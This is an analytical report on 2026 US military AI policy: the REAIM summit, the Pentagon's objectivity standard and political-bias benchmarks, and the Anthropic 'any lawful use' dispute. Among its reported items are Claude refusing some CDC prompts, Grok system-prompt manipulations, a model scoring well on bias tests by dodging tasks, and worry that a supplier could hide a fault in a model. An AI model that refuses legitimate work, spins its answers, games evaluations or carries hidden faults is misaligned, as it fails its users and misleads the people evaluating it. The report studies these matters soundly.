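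If Medeiros is right, American strength may have made Beijing more willing to talk, which would support the argument for signaling. But the officials were responding to the general power of the new models, after months of rapid progress and a war, and nothing connects their interest to Hegseth's memo. The talks do not disprove the arms-race prediction either, because China could discuss limits while speeding up its own programs.

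China endorsed the statement from the first international summit on responsible military AI, in 2023, but not the one from the second, in 2024. In 2024 it mainly objected to language about keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. China declined again in February 2026, but that text did not mention nuclear weapons, so the 2024 objection cannot explain the latest refusal.

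### The allies and the February summit in Spain

Allied forces have a practical reason to study the strategy, since they may have to fight alongside an "AI-first" American military. The Royal Australian Air Force published a neutral summary on a staff training website, including the seven projects and the push for more computing power. Abou-Elias and Hartung complained that Hegseth had given no real guidance on coordinating with allies.

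On 4 and 5 February, Spain hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series founded by the Netherlands and South Korea, in A Coruña. The summit gave governments a more formal occasion to take a position. It met less than four weeks after Hegseth signed the memo and before the war with Iran began, so the delegates were not reacting to AI's use in that war.

| Summit | Countries endorsing the final document | United States | China |
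|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 on the day, 45 on Spain's later list | No | No |

*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, Reuters, 2026) reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the day. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, Singapore, 2026) put the number at 40 by 26 February, and an undated list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has 45 names. Support fell after Seoul, but by less than the first reports implied.

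The declaration (REAIM, 2026) is not legally binding. It calls for robust testing, legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, audit trails and training before operational use, and it states that decision-support software should not replace human judgment. It encourages each country to name a coordinator, such as a chief responsible AI officer, and to consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. The declaration also warns that rapid advances, even artificial superintelligence, may outpace methods for checking that systems are safe.

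The declaration's support for testing contrasts sharply in tone with the January memo. But the 2020 principles and Directive 3000.09 already covered much of this, so the United States could have endorsed the declaration without rewriting many of its existing rules.

Washington objected more to international rule-making. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting an earlier one. It said the new resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology and American forces. Just Security connects the low American profile in A Coruña to the "hard-nosed realism" of the January memo. But the UN vote came almost three months before the memo, and the Trump administration had already let an American-led declaration on responsible military AI lapse in 2025. The strategy and the refusal in A Coruña are better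 understood as results of the same policy than as cause and effect.

Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears that Washington would annex Greenland. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma". Every country might be safer if all accepted limits, but each fears losing out if it holds back and its adversaries don't. He concluded that fast progress by Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on using it responsibly.

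Most of America's close allies signed. Spain's list of signatories includes 24 of NATO's 32 members, among them Britain, France, Germany and Canada, as well as Australia, Japan and South Korea. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are missing. They have reason to fear Russia and to avoid annoying Washington, but geography alone does not explain their absence, because Finland, Norway and Ukraine also border Russia and endorsed the text.

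The summit ended without a decision on whether to hold a fourth. A UN General Assembly resolution sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea had meanwhile called for three days of informal talks on military AI, scheduled for June 2026 in Geneva.

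## The "not woke" standard for AI models

At Starbase, three weeks before the delegates met in A Coruña, Hegseth had given his own definition of responsible military AI. "Department of War AI will not be woke," he said, using the conservative term for left-wing views on race, sex and identity. "It will work for us." According to the department's transcript, he also said the Pentagon was not building "chatbots for an Ivy League faculty lounge". He said he would judge models only on whether they were "factually accurate, mission relevant, without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications".

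The January memo is narrower and never uses the word "woke". In the text published by the Department of War, Hegseth barred models with "ideological 'tuning' that interferes with their ability to provide objectively truthful responses" and gave the CDAO 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity". Under this wording, suppliers may tune a model as long as its answers stay truthful. Objectivity is "a primary procurement criterion", alongside quick delivery of new models. The memo treats political slant and suppliers' limits on military use as separate issues, whereas in the speech Hegseth treated such limits as a kind of ideology.

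### From the executive order to the Pentagon's buyers

The rule goes back to President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to manipulate answers in favor of "dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

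Trump's first example was a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. He did not name the model, but the description fits Google's Gemini, which drew an outcry over such pictures in February 2024. The Pentagon later chose Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil.

The order is easier on suppliers than its title suggests. A company can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its model's system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), specifications or test results. But if a supplier breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

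The White House Office of Management and Budget issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* in December 2025 to explain how to apply the order. Agencies must ask each supplier for its acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. Mondaq's *In bid to ban woke AI, White House imposes transparency requirements* notes that the guidance bars no particular model. Hickok (2026) objected that the guidance lets suppliers evaluate themselves.

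The budget office exempted national security systems, though it encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them too. It referred agencies to existing policies for those systems, including the Pentagon's 2022 responsible AI pathway. Less than a month later, Hegseth redefined responsible AI and made no exception for classified systems.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying rules. The Energy Department issued its instructions on 8 May in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). The Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates only on 20 October, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). John Tenaglia, who runs the Pentagon's contracting policy, told buyers that they had to comply with the White House rules but could adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

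### Why every chatbot is tuned

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), a model at this stage is a poor assistant because it may continue a question about the capital of France with another question, such as what the capital of Germany is. Developers then tune the model in two steps. First, they teach it to answer by training it on prompts paired with good responses. Then people rank several of its answers to the same prompt, and the developers train it to produce the kind of answer that ranks highly.

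The people doing the ranking need rules for deciding which political questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion, and when the model should decline to take sides. Even a developer that wants a neutral model has to make these decisions. Fortune (2025) reported, for example, that Anthropic rewrote Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and require neutral terms. This is still tuning on political subjects, although its purpose is to reduce bias.

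A literal ban on tuning would therefore leave the Pentagon without a usable chatbot. Hegseth's condition that tuning must not interfere with truthful answers is more practical, because buyers can test the answers without knowing everything about the training.

### What a test could measure

Testers can measure at least three things, the first of which is factual accuracy. They can easily check a treaty's date or a missile's published range against a reliable source, but much military work involves judgment. Mark Dalton, of a free-market think tank, asked what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities" (R Street Institute's *Tech leader*).

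Testers can also check whether a model treats opposing views evenly by asking it to argue both sides of an issue and comparing the quality of the arguments. They can count refusals too, but they first have to agree on what counts as one. Timoneda counts an answer that lists both sides without choosing one as a refusal, while another tester might call it balanced. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 83.6 percent of the questions in Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. The model avoided taking sides this way, but its answers would not have helped anyone who wanted a recommendation.

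An invented example shows how these measures can conflict. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives a typical pair of test prompts, which ask a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the Democrats' 2010 health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and then that it weakens it. Suppose two models both write three good paragraphs in favor of the law. Asked for the case against it, they respond differently:

- **Model A** writes three paragraphs about higher premiums, a narrower choice of doctors and paperwork. It also claims, falsely, that the law reduced the number of Americans with insurance.
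- **Model B** replies in two sentences that the law is controversial, that critics point to higher premiums and that supporters point to wider coverage.

In a paired-prompt test, a grader compares each model's two answers. Model A gets a high score because it argued both sides equally thoroughly, while Model B should get a low one because it argued only for the law. But graders can disagree. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a second grader, sometimes accepted a polite answer that had not done what the user asked.

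Another method is a left-right scale. The grader reads one left-wing and one right-wing text on the subject, then scores the answer from 1 (as left-wing as the first) to 5 (as right-wing as the second). *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses this method. Model A would score a 4 or 5, and Model B would score a balanced 3.

The grader fact-checks each claim, so Model A loses points for its false statement about insurance, and Model B gets full marks for two safe sentences.

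Model B wins on two of the three methods even though it did not do the task. The user asked for Model A's slant, and Trump's order allows judgments that the user prompts. An officer who asks for the strongest case against a plan needs an answer like Model A's, but without its false claim. A benchmark that used only the left-right scale would steer the Pentagon toward the less useful model.

### How Grok, Gemini and their rivals score

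Recent tests measure different kinds of behavior, so their results are hard to combine. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a November 2025 test of six models using paired prompts. The test had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests* from Stephen's Lighthouse. Anthropic had an interest in the result and used Claude as the main grader, but GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5's even-handedness verdicts 92 percent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's notes on the test.

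The Washington Post asked models political questions and classified the arguments in their replies as left-wing or right-wing (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the Post limited each answer to 30 words, which made it harder to include both sides.

Timoneda ran 7,500 longer conversations with six systems. Scripted users first revealed their opinions in small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, the score ranged from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

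| Test | Grok | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness on paired prompts, November 2025 (Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025)) | Grok 4: 96% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | GPT-5: 89% |
| Arguments in short answers, June 2026 (The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*) | Left-wing more often than right-wing | Gemini 3.1 Pro: both sides in 93% of answers | GPT-5.5: only left-wing arguments in 80% |
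| Abortion, refusals, published September 2026 (Timoneda) | Grok 4.3: 85% | Gemma 4, an open model related to Gemini: 100% | GPT-5.5: 7% |
| Abortion, average score when the model took a position (Timoneda) | 0.07 for strong conservatives, 4.05 for strong liberals | None | 4.82 for strong conservatives, 8.40 for strong liberals |

Claude scored 95 percent in Anthropic's test. In Timoneda's test, it took a position on abortion in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and almost never in answers to other users. All six systems readily adapted to the user's opinion about pineapple on pizza, so an inability to adapt does not explain their caution about abortion.

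These results give some support to the complaint that chatbots lean left, especially for GPT-5.5. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), reviewing earlier studies, notes that the evidence on Grok is mixed. Grok gave the most right-leaning responses in the Post's test but still used left-wing arguments more often than right-wing ones. On abortion it was clearly conservative, but that finding rests on only 122 answers. Grok's behavior also changes between versions. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had moved noticeably as politics in Washington changed.

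A model's slant on abortion may matter little in military work. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), researchers had several models label the partisanship of news coverage. Versions of Grok and Gemini matched human labels about as well as an OpenAI model did, despite the models' reported political differences. A model can therefore have political leanings and still do a well-defined task fairly.

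Questions about wars are closer to the Pentagon's needs. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.4 mini both leaned substantially toward Ukraine, but Grok more readily wrote in support of the United States and Israel. The way the prompts were constructed also changed both models' measured stances. A military benchmark would need several versions of each question so that evaluators don't mistake an effect of wording for a political opinion.

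### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI has repeatedly changed Grok's political behavior. In 2023 its leaders promised a more neutral model after an early audit found that Grok leaned left, and by 2025 its answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right, according to Timoneda.

Some of the changes were to the system prompt. In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change and started publishing Grok's system prompts.

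In July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, then deleted the line after the "MechaHitler" posts. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents that on 12 July xAI added an instruction that answers must not come from the "stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a Grok 4 system prompt that let the model ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question. Under that instruction, Grok could have declined to write the one-sided case in the example above.

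These were changes to the public service, but a score from one month is a poor guide to any product whose instructions change the next month. The budget office lists system prompts among the optional disclosures, so a buyer who requests only the minimum might not see them.

### The missing benchmarks

The CDAO's objectivity benchmarks were due on 9 April 2026, but there is no public evidence that it produced them.

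In March, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that runs the same tests on each new model, under the name MYSTIC DEPOT (DefenseScoop (2026)). Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reports that the request was for "mission-specific benchmarks" and does not mention political objectivity. Such software could run an objectivity test, but someone would have to write the test first.

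On 14 October, GAO still described objectivity as a primary procurement criterion. Six days later, Tenaglia told buyers to use suppliers' documents to decide whether a model complied with Trump's principles. Harper's account of his guidance mentions no CDAO benchmarks, though the guidance would have been an obvious place for them if they had been ready for use in contracts. The CDAO may have written an internal version, but a delay would not be surprising because Dalton had called the 90-day deadline unrealistic and Oliverio reported that the office's Responsible AI Division was short of staff.

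No known Pentagon purchase has depended on a model's objectivity. The Pentagon awarded its contracts to the four main AI companies before Hegseth wrote the rule. ChatGPT then joined GenAI.mil in August, as Vincent reported, even though the Post had found two months earlier that the model behind the public version usually gave only left-wing arguments. The military version may answer differently.

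### Straight answers and political pressure

Supporters of the standard can argue that commanders need direct answers. A commander who asks how religious or tribal loyalties will affect a militia might get a vague answer from a model trained to avoid generalizing about groups. Trump's order cites an AI model's answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The case is absurd, but a model that ranked harms this way would be dangerous in a military headquarters. Dalton, who criticized the rule for mixing technical needs with politics, agreed that the military needs factually accurate answers.

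Critics worry about who decides what counts as objective. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, objects that Hegseth left the term undefined and gave contracting officers no method for judging it, while the government was losing many of its experienced buyers. An official could therefore reject a disfavored company's model as biased, and the company would have no published test to cite in its defense. Brookings warns that companies might make their models more conservative to please the administration, and that this would undermine trust in the models.

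The effects could also reach the public. The Pentagon is such a large customer that its contract terms can become rules for the whole industry, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Suppliers could limit this by building separate versions for the government, which Holland & Knight suggested they might have to consider.

The Pentagon showed that it will punish an AI supplier when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 27 February 2026, as Tillipman recounts. That dispute was about limits on military use, and there is no evidence that officials applied the objectivity rule. But under the standard Hegseth announced at Starbase, they could also have called Anthropic's limits "ideological constraints" and rejected its models for that reason.

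## The "any lawful use" rule and the break with Anthropic

The Pentagon broke with Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In the January memo, Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, so that suppliers could not forbid lawful military uses. By early December 2026, one federal court had ruled that the government punished Anthropic illegally, and another had upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company under a different law.

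### What the clause changes

AI companies usually require customers to follow a policy that prohibits certain uses of their models. OpenAI's policy banned military uses until January 2024, and Google's 2018 principles ruled out weapons. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

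These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see what military users typed into Claude. The "any lawful use" clause removes a supplier's list of forbidden uses, so only the law restricts use, and the law has gaps in both areas that worried Anthropic.

The first gap concerns data the government buys. Investigators usually need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but American agencies have bought similar records from data brokers without one. Analysts can make only limited use of records on a million people if they have to read them by hand, but a model could combine them into a profile of each person. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael that AI made surveillance of Americans possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect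 more information about Americans than its user intended.

Federal law contains no general ban on weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval. The law of war still requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment, but the Pentagon wrote that policy and can revise it.

Congress could close either gap with a statutory ban, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. A promise to Anthropic covers only Claude and ends with the contract.

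It is unclear whether the under secretary for acquisition had put standard wording into every AI contract by the 8 July deadline. In the fall of 2025, before Hegseth signed the memo, the Pentagon had already demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses".

### From trusted supplier to "supply chain risk"

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they could also use Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Michael later said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

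The disagreement began during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei wrote on 15 January that his proposals reflected what Anthropic knew about Claude's abilities and failures, and that he was not questioning the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

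Meanwhile, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the break that the company did not object to that use.

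Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. These threats implied contradictory views of Claude, as a danger to the military and as essential to it.

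Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this stopped those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

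Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Claude, and by September Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models.

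### The arguments over the two conditions

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the military fights. Congress and the president set limits on the armed forces, and voters can replace them but can't vote out an AI company's executives. It is also unclear what terms such as "autonomous warfare" cover. The crew of a ship under attack by a swarm of drones may need software that fires faster than a person can approve each shot, and they would have no time to ask a supplier whether its contract allows that.

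Michael said Anthropic had proposed something close to this. By his account of a 4 December meeting, the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. The America First Policy Institute supports the Pentagon's position. In the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

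Anthropic bases its argument about weapons on its knowledge of its own product. Amodei said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Manufacturers commonly set such limits, and a military that ignored them would take a technical risk as well as a legal one.

Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was different, because it feared partly that Claude would be too good at it. That is a judgment about what the law should permit, and the Pentagon's point about elected government is stronger here. But Anthropic was refusing only to supply its own model. It was not trying to stop the government from buying another company's model for surveillance, and it had offered to help with the switch.

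The Pentagon may generally make the "any lawful use" clause a condition of doing business, and a company may decline. The lawsuits were about what else the government may do to a company that declines.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
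|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Early ruling | Blocked the government's actions on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion |
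| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

Judge Rita Lin's August ruling in California covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors as well as the formal designation. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for protected speech. The evidence she cited included Hegseth's complaint about the company's "arrogance" and Michael's claim that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile "through the press". She also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by giving Anthropic no notice of the measures and no chance to respond first.

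Lin found that the designation also broke the 2010 law. Congress had aimed that law at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Hegseth had not explained which milder measures he considered. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth used one from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorized banning contractors from doing other business with the company. Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she confirmed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

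The government changed its technical argument during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic could shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic replied that a model in use on military systems is a fixed copy that the company cannot access. The government then stopped defending Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a fault in a future version.

That fear has some basis, because testing can miss a hidden fault. At the May hearing in the other case, Judge Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version of Claude before anyone may use it, and the government conceded to Lin's district court that Claude was no riskier than similar models. Lin concluded that only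 the government's professed lack of trust set Anthropic apart.

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the exclusion. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against judicial control over how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, ruled for the Pentagon under the broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product in order to "deny" its function. As CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange or control and "deny" to mean decline to grant, so neither word requires a bad motive.

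The 2010 and 2018 laws could treat the same supplier differently. If a supplier openly announced that its next model would refuse to analyze bulk data on Americans, it would pose no supply chain risk under Lin's reading of the 2010 law, because it would have subverted nothing. But under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, the Pentagon could exclude it for setting up its product to withhold a function.

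Katsas also answered the argument about fixed copies. He wrote that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", so it will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes each one through training. Hegseth's order to make new models available within 30 days increases the military's dependence on those training decisions, whichever company makes them.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic. Katsas accepted that the company's advocacy for AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term. The courts were judging different measures, which makes the two findings easier to reconcile. The refusal is a sufficient reason for the Pentagon to stop using Claude, but it does not explain why Trump ordered the housing finance regulator to stop too,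 or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from customers' civilian business. Lin's finding is most convincing for those wider measures.

The D.C. Circuit also excused the lack of advance notice. The majority held that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference, because the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March and Hegseth rejected the company's request for reconsideration on 3 June.

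Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress had meant deliberate deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a narrower purpose. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warned that the ruling makes ordinary licensing terms risky for other contractors.

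Hegseth celebrated the decision by posting "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk", and his spokesman said it completely validated the department's position, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). That overstated the result, because the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, and her ruling remained in effect.

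On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have the case reheard, either by the same three judges or by the full court. It argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The court had given no public sign of a decision by early December, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law still stood.

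### The terms other suppliers accepted

Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. At the February meeting, Hegseth had told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. xAI had accepted the military's terms by late February, when Axios reported its deal for classified systems. Google's published principles no longer ruled out weapons. This evidence does not show the exact wording that xAI or Google signed.

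OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that day, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was criticizing a rival that had just gained from Anthropic's loss, but some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the wider dispute.

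Through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, The Intercept obtained contract papers that give more detail about OpenAI's terms. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract called for a special model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted the expanded contract that day, three weeks before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

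OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the signed contract contained those words. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed them in a draft and removed them when the company objected. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The papers therefore show that the Pentagon wanted the clause, but not whether OpenAI ever agreed to it.

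A clause about refusals would go further than "any lawful use", because a supplier can give up the right to forbid a task and still deliver a model that refuses to do it. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement. Disease specialists and soldiers have good reason to want fewer such refusals. But a model often can't tell from a request whether the intended use is lawful, so training it to refuse as little as possible could also make it more willing to help with illegal uses.

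## February to December 2026: which models reached which networks

The break with Anthropic affected the Pentagon's unclassified and classified systems differently. GenAI.mil provides chatbots to staff for unclassified work. Claude was due to be added but never was. On classified systems such as Maven, analysts and targeting officers use models through other companies' software, under separate contracts and security approvals. Claude was already running there, so the Pentagon had to remove it and find replacements.

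A model approved for one side still needs separate approval for the other, and a signed agreement does not mean anyone can use the model yet.

| System | Supplier and product | Agreement or announcement | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil (unclassified, IL5) | Google, Gemini for Government | 9 December 2025 | Open since the same day |
| GenAI.mil (unclassified, IL5) | xAI, now part of SpaceX, Grok for Government | 22 December 2025 | Open since 31 August 2026 |
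| GenAI.mil (unclassified, IL5) | OpenAI, ChatGPT Mil | 9 February 2026 | Open since 31 August 2026 |
| GenAI.mil | Anthropic, Claude | Listed as "coming soon" in December 2025 | Never opened |
| Classified systems | Anthropic, Claude | In use before 2026 | About 90% of the work moved to other models by 10 September 2026 |
| Classified systems | xAI/SpaceX, Grok | Deal reported 23 February; SpaceX agreement 1 May 2026 | In use in Maven by June |
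| Classified systems | OpenAI, ChatGPT | 1 May 2026 | In use in Maven by September |
| Classified systems | Google | 1 May 2026 | In testing in June; no public report of regular use |
| Classified systems | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | 1 May 2026 | Agreements only; no public list of what each has installed |

### The wait for ChatGPT and Grok

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would put a custom version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, but gave no launch date. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a product for unclassified work that runs in an authorized government cloud. The company suggested using it to summarize policy, draft contracting papers and write compliance checklists. Google had suggested similar uses for Gemini two months earlier. OpenAI promised not to train its public models on the Pentagon's data, and said that its safeguards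 would support "all lawful uses", the condition Anthropic was then resisting.

Developers started that month on a version that could handle controlled unclassified information, according to Tucker. In mid-June an OpenAI official expected it to open in "early July" (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). On 2 July the Pentagon was still only planning to add models (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT Mil opened on 31 August, the same day as Grok and about eight weeks later than OpenAI had expected.

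The Pentagon did not explain in its press release why Grok, which Hegseth had promised for January, was seven months late. ChatGPT's rollout suggests that most of the delay was ordinary. ChatGPT opened 203 days after it was announced. At the same pace, Grok would have been ready around 13 July, counting from xAI's agreement on 22 December. Hegseth's promise allowed only 40 days from that agreement to the end of January.

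He may have been going by Gemini, which Google had opened to the whole department on the day of the announcement. But Google's cloud already had IL5 approval. The other two companies each had to prepare a military version of their product, place it in an approved environment and pass the security tests, which took months for ChatGPT.

About seven weeks of Grok's delay remain unexplained. The January deepfake scandal and officials' doubts about Grok's safety could have slowed the approval. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February and the renaming of the product to Starshield AI may have added legal and administrative work. The Pentagon may also have held Grok back to open both products together. The joint opening fits that explanation, but it also fits a problem with GenAI.mil itself that delayed both suppliers. It is harder to explain if the scandal alone kept Grok off the site until the end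 of August.

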